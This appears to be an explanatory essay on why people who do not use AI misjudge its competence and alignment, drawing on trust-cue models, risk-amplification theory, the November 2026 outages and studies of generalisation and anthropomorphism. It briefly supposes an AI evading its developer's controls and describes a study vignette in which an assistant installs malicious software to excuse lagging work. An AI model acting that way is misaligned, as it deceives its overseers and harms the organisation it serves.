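The evidence that people overtrust individual answers is the strongest, because Steyvers and colleagues measured belief and accuracy on the same questions. Repeating the experiment with current models and a typical mix of questions would strengthen it further. If models now get nearly all of those questions right, the overtrust may have shrunk or reversed. The claim that people underrate the best systems rests mainly on how fast those systems have improved, because pollsters have hardly measured what people think the systems can do.

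The cell for developers' competence is unknown because there is very little polling to compare with the evidence we have, most of which is about Anthropic. The cell for systems' alignment is unknown because the evidence itself is poor, and little of it covers the tools that make decisions about applicants and patients. Even with a perfect opinion poll, we couldn't tell whether people trust those tools too much.

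The conclusion about developers' alignment could be wrong if the grades are too harsh, or if people distrust the companies for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as their politics or wealth. In the second case, the level of distrust would be right by luck. It would also be unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' standard, and it wouldn't fall if the companies became more responsible.

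## How is information about AI distorted on its way to the public?

Most non-users can't test the AI systems that affect them, so they depend on what other people tell them. Even if everyone involved is honest, the information can change a lot before it reaches them. This happened to a claim about AI in November 2026, after a series of outages at banks, technology companies and government agencies:

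1. AI models found security flaws in widely used software.
2. Technical staff hurried to fix the flaws before hackers could exploit them, and some of the fixes broke other things.
3. Bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) told Congress that these fixes had caused outages.
4. The Washington Sun reported what Congress had heard.
5. The technology site Futurism covered that report in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), under a headline that named AI as the cause of the outages.
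6. A reader who saw only the headline might have told a friend that AI had taken down the banks.

The AI did its job well at the first step, but by the last step it sounds as if the AI malfunctioned or attacked someone. Tangermann's article does explain the role of the fixes, and The Next Web covered the same report under a more accurate headline, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* for AI-found flaws (Stanciuc, 2026). Two people who each read only one of these headlines could therefore have formed quite different beliefs about AI.

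### Second-hand cues

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, by Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, presents a Trustworthiness Assessment Model that helps to locate such errors. In this model, people can't observe a system's trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues such as a test score, a company's logo or a colleague's opinion. To judge a system accurately, they need access to relevant cues, and they have to notice those cues and weigh them correctly.

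For the job applicant, a relevant cue would be how often a screening tool marks down qualified people with gaps in their employment history. The vendor may have that figure but not publish it, in which case she can't use it, however carefully she reasons. If the vendor does publish it, she still has to find it, perhaps deep in a technical document, and realise that it is more relevant to her than the tool's overall accuracy.

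Schlicker and colleagues distinguish primary cues, which come directly from the system, from secondary cues, which come from someone else's assessment of it. Non-users get mostly secondary cues. These may be deliberately false, like Volkswagen's fraudulent emissions data, or honestly mistaken. They may also be incomplete, because someone wanted to be brief or had to protect a trade secret. And they reflect the standards of whoever produced them, so an employer who says a screening tool works well may mean that it saves money.

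An error near the start of the chain can affect everyone after it. To adapt an example from Schlicker and colleagues, suppose a system recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% accuracy on dark skin. If nine in ten of the developer's test patients have light skin, the overall accuracy is 93.5%, and the developer publishes only that figure. A certifier awards a label based on it, a hospital buys the system because of the label, and a newspaper reports that the hospital's new system is 94% accurate. Nobody has lied, but a patient with dark skin who believes the newspaper will overtrust the system by 14 percentage points.

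The certifier, the hospital and the newspaper all depend on one test, but because they seem to agree, he may also feel surer than he should. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) note in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that people tend to believe a factual statement more after hearing it several times, especially from different sources. If the developer later corrects its figure, few of the newspaper's readers will find out.

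People also change messages as they pass them on. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) arranged 154 people in 14 chains. The first person in each chain read balanced articles about nuclear energy or food additives and wrote a message for the next person, and each later person wrote a new message based on the one they received. In the nuclear chains, people distorted many statements, and each statement had a 37% chance of disappearing every time the message was passed on. At that rate, only a quarter of the original statements would survive three retellings (0.63³ ≈ 0.25), so a qualification like "but only indirectly" would probably soon be lost.

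The messages about nuclear energy, which participants dreaded more than food additives, also became more negative along the chain, while those about food additives showed no clear trend. Partway along, Jagiello and Hills split each chain in two and gave the next person in one branch the original articles. In the nuclear chains, that person's message was still much more negative than the first one, and not significantly less negative than the message in the other branch. With only seven chains for each topic, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from reintroducing the articles.

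Nobody in this experiment wrote about AI, but messages about an AI catastrophe may well become more negative as they spread, because such a catastrophe would be involuntary, uncontrollable and deadly, which are the features that make people dread a risk. The same is probably not true of messages about a chatbot that gets a film's release date wrong.

### Amplified and muffled risks

Kasperson and colleagues tried to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes provoke huge public reactions. They argue that scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends all act as "amplification stations", which strengthen some signals about a risk and weaken or drop others. People respond to what they hear, and their responses have further effects.

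The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone, but it led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. In another example, Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of a famous cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of that kind of cheese, from all producers, fell by more than 25%.

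Something similar could happen to AI companies after a competitor fails. If the public relates to AI only as a kind of institution, as Knowles and Richards argue, one bad system lowers trust in all of them. On their account, this generalization isn't simply a mistake, because an untrustworthy system in use suggests that the rules for AI have failed. But it leaves public trust with poor resolution, meaning that trust varies little with how trustworthy each system is.

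According to Kasperson and colleagues, people may worry more about a risk when there is a lot of information about it, when experts dispute that information, when reports are dramatic, or when the wording calls up frightening images. A small accident in a system that people think nobody understands can also worry them more than a deadly train crash, because they take it as a sign that worse may follow. This reaction can be sensible, since an AI system that evades its developer's controls without harming anyone may reveal more about future dangers than a costly but ordinary software fault.

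The same process can also make risks seem smaller than they are. Kasperson and colleagues' examples from the 1980s include indoor radon and driving without a seat belt, which worried the public less than they should have. A biased screening tool may be another such risk, because it harms people through thousands of separate rejections that the public doesn't see. News about AI could therefore make people worry too much about some systems and too little about others.

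Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk that society then distorts. An essay from the James Hutton Institute raises the question of whether their theory is about disproportionate media coverage or about a risk that actually grows. The difference matters for calibration. If coverage of an AI system doubles while its failure rate stays the same, greater fear of failure is a mistake. But if fear itself does damage, for example by causing a run on a bank, some of the extra fear is accurate. The theory can help explain why a reaction grew, but judging whether it was too strong still requires separate evidence about the system.

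### The outages of November 2026

Such evidence exists for some of the November outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Hackers breached an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident. The table combines this account with those in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026).

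| Outage | Official explanation | Evidence that AI played a part |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft**, 11 or 12 November | A software bug dating from July, heavy traffic and reduced server capacity | None; Microsoft said AI agents were not the cause |
| **Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)**, 13 November | A flood of data that destabilised old air traffic equipment | None from the FAA, which was still investigating |
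| **JPMorgan Chase**, 16 November | A software bug | Disputed; a senator's office linked "banking outages" to security fixes |
| **Apple**, 17 November | An internal update | None |
| **NSA**, 17 November | Systems that did not restart properly after security fixes | Indirect; AI had helped to find the flaws |

*Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive also blamed AI-related security fixes for recent banking glitches. So AI probably contributed indirectly to the NSA outage and to some of the banking glitches. There is little reason to think it contributed to the other incidents, although companies may not have disclosed everything.

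The public also heard a more dramatic version from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, who told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", meaning superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. His source was a technology industry contact he wouldn't name. In the same interview, he said he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack and called the incidents "all individually unrelated".

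Fortune ran Lichtenberg's article about the interview under a headline that described people's bank accounts as "under attack from rogue AI", although the article itself explains that the FAA, Microsoft and Chase had not blamed AI. It also quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said he had "the same intuition as Mullin's contact". A cabinet secretary and a well-known academic had now backed an anonymous person's theory, but neither had added much evidence.

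Other rumours had even less basis in fact. The government had scheduled a routine test of its emergency alert system for 17 November. *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how anonymous cryptocurrency accounts warned that banks and the internet would shut down that day, and how short videos in French and Russian spread the warning. A Facebook video with more than 57,000 likes suggested that an "AI takeover" might be coming. *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* (Watford, 2026) reports that someone altered footage of President Donald Trump to make him seem to announce a blackout. The account that shared it was also promoting cryptocurrency.

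Nearly everything Kasperson and colleagues list was present. People filed 6.4 million US outage reports in a week with the tracking site Downdetector, according to Fortune's *Outage* page. Experts and officials disagreed in public about AI's role, and "rogue AI" is a very frightening image for a headline. The fear also affected what people bought, and generators began selling out on Costco's website, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *The Public Is Prepping for Disaster*. In the press round-up *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), AI is the "chief suspect", but the cluster of outages is probably a "lumpy coincidence". On 3 December, Fortune was still hedging with a question mark in the headline of a commentary, *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026).

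It is hard to tell how much any of this changed people's trust in AI. The political scientist Joseph Uscinski told Watford that viral posts don't show a broader shift in public beliefs, and people who bought generators may not have been thinking about AI at all. If the coverage had an effect, it probably lowered trust, partly for the wrong reason, because AI had not attacked the banks. But the fixes were urgent because attackers can use powerful AI tools too, so anyone who concluded that AI is creating new dangers for banks was roughly right.

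### Exaggerated claims and selected results

Companies that sell AI have an obvious reason to raise the public's trust in it. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, had agreed to pay $400,000 in total to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold AI to drive-through restaurants, had claimed its product eliminated the need for people to take orders, when the vast majority of orders needed human help.

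In these cases the SEC was protecting investors, but a case the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against Workado in April 2025 matters more to non-users. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said independent testing had found it was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text, little better than chance. A teacher who believed the advertisement could have overtrusted the tool and falsely accused a student who doesn't use AI of cheating.

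The FTC's order requires Workado to have evidence for such claims in future. But enforcement comes after a claim has spread, and people who saw the advertisement may never hear about the order. Those who do may start to doubt honest companies too.

A company can also mislead people with accurate results. In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had scored very well on LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. Meta had mentioned that the tested version was experimental, but this was easy to miss.

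*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) later reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Publishing only the best of many results exaggerates a model's ability, even if each result is genuine. If all 27 versions were equally good and luck varied their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

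### Warnings as advertising

Developers also warn that their products could be dangerous. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it was concerned that people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

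Some critics regard warnings that AI might end the world as a form of advertising, because they imply that the product is very powerful. Others think the warnings distract people from harm that AI already causes. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, argued in 2023 that some large companies were encouraging fear of extinction to get regulation that would burden their competitors.

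Developers reply that staying silent would be worse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned about job losses in a May 2025 conversation with Axios and said that companies building the technology have a duty to be honest about what is coming. Many people with no AI product to sell, including prominent academics, also signed the 2023 statement.

A warning about AI can be good advertising and still be true, so exposing the motive behind it doesn't settle much. The actions of people who gain nothing from the advertising are more informative. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. The bank would hardly have spent that money to make Anthropic look impressive. Its spending is good evidence that AI has become very capable at finding security flaws, though we can infer little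 from it about the risk of extinction.

If people believe these warnings, their competence trust in AI systems should rise and their alignment trust should fall. Their trust in developers could rise or fall, because the same warning can seem candid to one person and cynical to another.

### News and politics

*How ChatGPT changed the media's narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2025) analysed more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 news articles published in the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Media attention to AI rose tenfold, and the articles came to associate AI more closely with danger. Journalists had good reason to write more about AI once millions of people were using it, so these changes don't prove that the coverage was distorted, although the risk presumably didn't grow tenfold in six months.

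Journalists can give a misleading impression even when every story is accurate. If a diagnostic system reads a million scans correctly and a thousand incorrectly, and newspapers report ten of the errors and two of the successes, readers will see five failures for every success, even though the system had a thousand successes for every failure. Kasperson and colleagues point out that the media give disproportionate coverage to rare and dramatic risks, and that people's estimates of the main causes of death are related to how much coverage each cause receives.

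Selective reporting can make AI look better as well as worse. A newspaper might report the launch of a new AI product but not the hundreds of offices where the product saves no time. A reader could therefore overestimate both how well typical products work and how often they cause disasters.

Politicians' messages may change faster than the evidence does. On 14 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later, the Washington Examiner reported that he had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with AI. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", but on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation". Some of these positions are compatible, since someone can want light rules and oppose strict ones.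 But a voter who heard only one of them could be reassured or alarmed, depending on which one it was.

Campaign groups have more consistent messages and a lot of money. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. So people with a stake in AI companies are paying for messages on both sides. If each side mostly persuades voters who already lean its way, the public could become as divided as Society B without any change in average trust.

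### Old impressions and weak features

Information can also become wrong without anyone distorting it. Suppose an AI system gives wrong answers 20% of the time and this rate halves every year. Someone who learned the original figure and heard nothing more would overestimate the error rate by 10 percentage points after one year and 15 after two. Schlicker and colleagues suggest putting an "expiration" date on some cues, such as performance figures. That would help people who read the figures, but most people's impressions of AI come from stories and chance encounters, which have no such date.

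In May 2024, some people saw advice to put glue on pizza in Google's new AI search summaries. Within days, Google said it had made more than a dozen improvements. Many people probably heard only about the glue, because that story was funnier and easier to repeat than news of the improvements.

Non-users often encounter AI in products like these, or in a shop's customer-service chatbot, where the company has a reason to choose a cheap model because it pays for every answer. Schlicker and colleagues cite research suggesting that a few personal experiences with a system influence laypeople more than large-scale tests do. People may then judge all AI by the weak system they used. Bank of America has 4,000 people fixing flaws that a much better model found, but a customer of the bank who knows AI only from a shop's chatbot that can't find her parcel might conclude that AI is too stupid to be dangerous.

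## How do people misjudge the information they receive?

The bank customer who decided that AI is stupid had accurate information, because the shop's chatbot couldn't find her parcel. She mistakenly drew a conclusion about other AI from that failure. People can misjudge AI this way even when no company, journalist or politician has distorted anything.

### From one task to another

If someone can teach calculus, we assume they can add up a bill. That assumption is less safe with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI abilities as "jagged", meaning they vary widely between tasks and contexts.

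In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from a language model's answer to one question to its performance on another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the other answer didn't change anyone's estimate, but some of the changes people did make were badly wrong. When a Llama-2 model worked out an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it could solve a simple arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong.

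The researchers trained a small language model to predict these judgements and used it to compare eight AI models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best if they would rely on any answer they thought more than 50% likely to be right. If they required 99%, it came last, but only narrowly, scoring 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the best model scored 0.392. Still, a more capable model can mislead cautious people more, because its successes make them too confident about questions it can't answer. These models are now very old, and the results about how people generalise are likely to last longer than the ranking.

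People generalise badly about AI partly because they expect it to find the same things difficult as they do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 414 school maths problems. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, and did no worse on the problems that people found hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on those, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers. They also lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after a hard one.

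Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's field experiment were closer to the position of non-users, because they judged a chatbot from other people's conversations with it. The experiment showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. Half saw mistakes that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which one to buy. The other half saw stranger mistakes, such as recommending baby food in reply to the same question. When offered a link to the chatbot or a link to parenting articles, 49% of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second. Yet the stranger answers were no less helpful, and the chatbot was usually accurate. Google's AI made a similarly strange mistake when it advised people to put glue on pizza, which probably damaged trust in it more than an equally useless but less bizarre answer would have.

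Later work suggests that the difficulty of a failed task doesn't always matter. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

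Anthis and colleagues suggest that people will accept an odd pattern of errors if it is clear enough to learn. People accept, for instance, that calculators are very good at arithmetic and can do nothing else. But participants in this experiment saw ten results and a summary, while a non-user may hear about a single failure. An exploratory analysis found signs that failures on easy tasks mattered more to people who rarely or never follow AI-related content. That would fit this difference in exposure, but it needs a separate test.

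### Human-like AI

A polite, fluent assistant sounds like a capable person, so people may assume that it also wants what a decent person would want. Their impression of competence would then turn into alignment trust. Parts of this process are supported by decent evidence. Manzini and colleagues cite research in which people trust machines more when they behave more socially, for example by being responsive, especially if the machines are also highly capable. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) also cites a user study in which human-like systems seemed more accurate.

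People also overestimate how closely AI's choices match human ones. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 Americans to make decisions such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they were close to GPT-4o's average choice. For every decision, their average prediction was closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Participants also expected the AI to choose much as they had themselves, and those with more experience of AI predicted no better.

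He and colleagues express both errors in one formula. Let a be what a person would choose, m what people would choose on average, and b the difference between the AI's choice and m. She expects the AI to choose:

ρa + (1 − ρ)m + rb

Here ρ measures how far she projects her own preferences onto the AI, and r measures how much of the AI's real difference from people she anticipates. Someone with accurate beliefs has a ρ of 0 and an r of 1. Suppose she would give the stranger 10 tokens, people would give 40 on average, and the AI gives 60. If ρ is 0.4 and r is 0.5, she expects the AI to give 4 + 24 + 10 = 38 tokens, which is 22 too few.

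An applicant who would forgive a gap in someone's employment history might expect a screening tool to do the same. She would then have too much alignment trust in the tool, although nobody has told her anything false. But He and colleagues didn't vary how human the AI seemed, so their results don't show that its manner caused the error. People projected their preferences onto other people about as strongly as onto the AI, but predicted other people more accurately.

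Dreyfuss and Raux gave some participants a human-like AI, which had a name and appeared to type its answers, and gave others a nameless "black box". Over 60 rounds, participants assigned maths problems to the AI or to a human and saw the results. The AI was better at the hard problems and worse at the easy ones. At the end, 34% of people in the human-like condition assigned both easy and hard problems to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box condition. The experiment was small, with 117 people, and concerned the AI's competence. A human-like manner could plausibly also increase trust in an AI's alignment, but these studies don't test this directly.

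Non-users more often read about AI than talk to it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether articles that describe AI in human-like terms affect readers' views. Some participants read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on their views about AI's impact on society, its safety or who is to blame when it causes harm. By contrast, 97 people who read articles about catastrophic risks viewed AI's impact on society more negatively afterwards.

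So the content of an article probably matters more than whether it describes AI as thinking. But participants read for less than an hour, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that years of reading such language could have a larger effect. A human-like voice on an insurer's phone line might also affect a customer more than an article does.

### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that bad news lowers trust more than good news raises it. He had asked about a hundred students how 45 imagined news events would change their trust in the managers of a nuclear power plant. One explanation is that bad news tends to be a specific, visible event, such as an accident, while good news is often a year without one.

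Later studies found that this asymmetry depends on what people already think. In 2004 Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon published a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news on average, but people with clear views mostly interpreted events to fit them. Only those with intermediate views clearly gave bad news more weight. In 2005 Mathew White and Richard Eiser found that the asymmetry also varies with how specific the news is and how risky people think the hazard is.

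Some evidence suggests the same asymmetry with AI. Vafa and colleagues' model, based on data they collected, predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. These figures don't measure how large the revisions were.

People can be justified in losing more trust after a wrong answer than they gain after a right one. Suppose a system is equally likely to be good, with 95% of its answers right, or mediocre, with 65% right. One right answer should raise the probability that it is good from 50% to only 59%, because a mediocre system would usually have got it right too. One wrong answer should lower it to about 13%. Failures are more informative when people expect success. People overreact only if they lower their trust further than this, or if they ignore a long run of successes that should have restored it.

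Many non-users have no firm view of AI, so they may resemble the people with middling views in Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey and react more to bad news than to good. Those who already fear AI may discount good news. Neither reaction would help a much-improved system regain their trust.

### Trust in place of knowledge

People who know little about a hazard often judge it by whether they trust the people in charge of it. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich tested this in 2000 by asking students about 25 hazards. Students who trusted the authorities saw smaller risks and larger benefits in hazards they knew little about, but trust made no clear difference when they felt well informed. In a related study with Claudia Roth, they found that this trust depended on whether people thought the authorities shared their values.

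A patient who has never heard of the software his hospital uses to read scans could use the same shortcut. If he trusts the hospital, he may accept the software without asking how many cancers it misses. Accepting it is reasonable if the hospital tested the system well, but not if the hospital bought it because it was cheap. The shortcut can therefore make trust too high or too low, depending on how well the institution chooses AI.

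Shared values are better evidence of alignment than of competence. An official who has the same worries as a patient will probably try to protect him, but may not know how to test an AI that reads scans. People also have to guess at an organisation's values, and a company can publish appealing values more easily than it can act on them.

Siegrist and Cvetkovich's evidence is correlational, so some people may trust a technology's regulators because they already like the technology and the regulators allow it. In later work on genetically modified food, Poortinga and Pidgeon found that trust in regulators looked more like a result of people's attitudes to the food than a cause of them. If AI is similar, a trusted regulator might reassure the public less than Siegrist and Cvetkovich's study suggests.

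### Party and group identity

People also take cues from groups they belong to. In experiments that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, students judged a welfare policy by its content if they didn't know which party supported it. When they did know, they tended to follow their own party, so that liberals would back a harsh policy and conservatives a generous one. Those who followed their party mostly believed that the content had persuaded them.

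Something like this may be starting to happen with AI. Since 2025, Democrats have become more concerned about it than Republicans. The gap is still small, and Roser notes that only around one in ten people in either party are more excited than concerned. The parties were further apart in 2025 on whether they trusted the US to regulate AI, as we would expect if trust depends partly on who is in government.

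But Democrats and Republicans may also want different things from regulation. If so, they could reasonably have different levels of alignment trust in the same government. An experiment like Cohen's could help separate these explanations by describing the same AI system to everyone, varying which party is said to support it, and asking how often people expect it to fail. The party label shouldn't affect their answers much unless it is evidence about the system.

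People may also treat AI as an outside group. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) asked 300 people how much they saw various algorithms and human workers as part of their own group. Algorithms scored 1.86 out of 7 and humans 5.34. People tend to see members of other groups as all alike, so when one algorithm fails, they may expect others to fail too.

### When one failure counts against others

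In one of Longoni and colleagues' studies, participants read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half were told that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make such mistakes in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. In another study, people who worked or had trained in technology showed a similar gap.

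This is unusually good evidence about non-users, because participants learned about the failure from the news and couldn't choose which system their state used. In further studies, people who read about an algorithm failing were also less willing to apply for benefits if their own state used an algorithm. A family could miss out on money it needs because of a mistake in another state.

The gap disappeared when participants learned that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common. So people weren't simply averse to algorithms. But the studies didn't compare people's expectations with real failure rates, so they can't show that people generalised too much.

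People also judge AIs in general by one AI's moral failure. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, told 684 people about an assistant called Ezal. In one version, Ezal deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. When Ezal was an AI, this raised participants' expectations of immoral behaviour from AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61 out of 7. When Ezal was human, their expectations of humans barely changed (4.05 and 4.15).

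Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but participants still expected worse behaviour from humans than from AIs. Participants had also known humans all their lives, so they learned almost nothing new from one more bad colleague. They had seen few AIs, so it was reasonable for them to learn more from one bad case.

How much one system's failure should lower trust in another depends on whether they share the cause of the failure. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that Kentucky's algorithm is badly flawed, then learns that Arkansas's is. If both states use the same algorithm, Kentucky's is badly flawed too, and if they don't, assume her estimate should stay at 30%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that they use the same one, her estimate should rise to 65% (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3). If she thinks the chance is 10%, it should rise to only 37%.

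The same reasoning applies when distrust of technology companies spreads to AI. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had deceived users about their control over their personal information. Someone might reasonably doubt that the company, now called Meta, will handle data responsibly in its AI products, because it is the same organisation and has similar reasons to collect data. But Facebook's record on privacy is weak evidence about whether Meta's models answer medical questions correctly.

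It is also weaker evidence about Anthropic, which has never run a social network, though competition may tempt both companies to cut corners. It is weaker still as evidence about a scan-reading AI from a specialist medical firm. Distrust becomes a bias when people extend it to organisations without the same incentives, or when it persists despite good evidence that a company is different. This bias could leave average alignment trust in developers about right while worsening its resolution, or how well it tracks differences between developers.

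### How the mechanisms compare

The table rates how strong the evidence is that each mechanism affects non-users' trust in AI. A strong rating doesn't mean the resulting trust is always wrong.

| Mechanism | Direction of error | Trust affected | Evidence for non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generalising between tasks** | Too high after success on a hard task, too low after failure on an easy one | Competence, in systems | Moderate; later results are mixed |
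| **Human-likeness** | Usually too high | Competence and perhaps alignment, in systems | Weak; wording in articles had little effect |
| **Bad news outweighing good** | Usually too low | All four cells | Weak for AI, moderate for other hazards |
| **Trust in place of knowledge** | Either | All four cells | Moderate for other hazards, but correlational |
| **Perceived shared values** | Either | Mainly alignment, in developers | Moderate for other hazards, but correlational |
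| **Party identity** | Either | Mainly alignment, in developers | Weak; polls can't separate it from real differences in values |
| **One AI's failure counting against others** | Too low if the systems differ | Competence and alignment, in systems | Strong for competence, moderate for alignment |
| **Distrust of technology companies** | Too low if the incentives differ | Mainly alignment, in developers | Weak; inferred from how distrust spreads between AI systems |

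## How can people who cannot assess AI judge those who do?

A customer who knows AI only from a shop's chatbot could learn more from people who test AI for a living. But those people disagree about how dangerous AI is, and she seems to need their knowledge to tell which of them to believe.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a layperson can rationally believe an expert without having seen the expert's evidence, which she might not understand anyway. On his account, she has good reasons to believe a claim if she has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe it. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

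Hardwig thinks a layperson who tried to work everything out for herself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. She can check one expert by asking others, but then she depends on the others. He allows her to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the matter or acts in bad faith. If even the best experts disagree, she must suspend belief or choose on a basis he admits isn't rational. Both problems are common in AI, because many leading experts work for AI companies and leading experts disagree about the risks.

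People who cannot assess AI can't fully rely on journalists to judge the experts for them. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, Time (2025) draws on his work as a science journalist during the COVID-19 pandemic to argue that journalists often lack the competence to assess what experts tell them. He cites media scholar Matt Carlson, who argues that journalists use quotations as a form of evidence, which spares them the work of deciding who is right.

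### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful about choosing between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

The dispute over whether advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe is a hard test for this list. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most famous prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio think the danger is serious, but LeCun has repeatedly dismissed it.

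A layperson usually can't check the technical premises of an expert's argument. Goldman thinks a layperson can still notice when one expert keeps rebutting the other's points and gets no answer, which is some evidence of greater expertise. In June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience thought so beforehand, and the vote afterwards moved only a few percentage points towards the sceptics. When both sides have replies ready, a listener may learn mainly who debates better.

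People who cannot assess AI can check how far experts agree with one another. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, so the figures are rough. They are still good evidence that worry about extinction is not limited to cranks, and that most AI researchers do not expect it.

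Credentials can't help people choose among three winners of the same prize. The three won it for making AI work, which is a different skill from predicting how it will affect society. Credentials are more useful for ruling people out, such as the anonymous cryptocurrency accounts that predicted a shutdown of the banks in November.

**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. (Some of this gap may be because companies choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs.) LeCun worked for Meta until late 2025, while Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. But each side can point to the other's interests, because LeCun now has a start-up that is betting against today's language models, and Bengio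 runs a non-profit that raises money to build safer AI.

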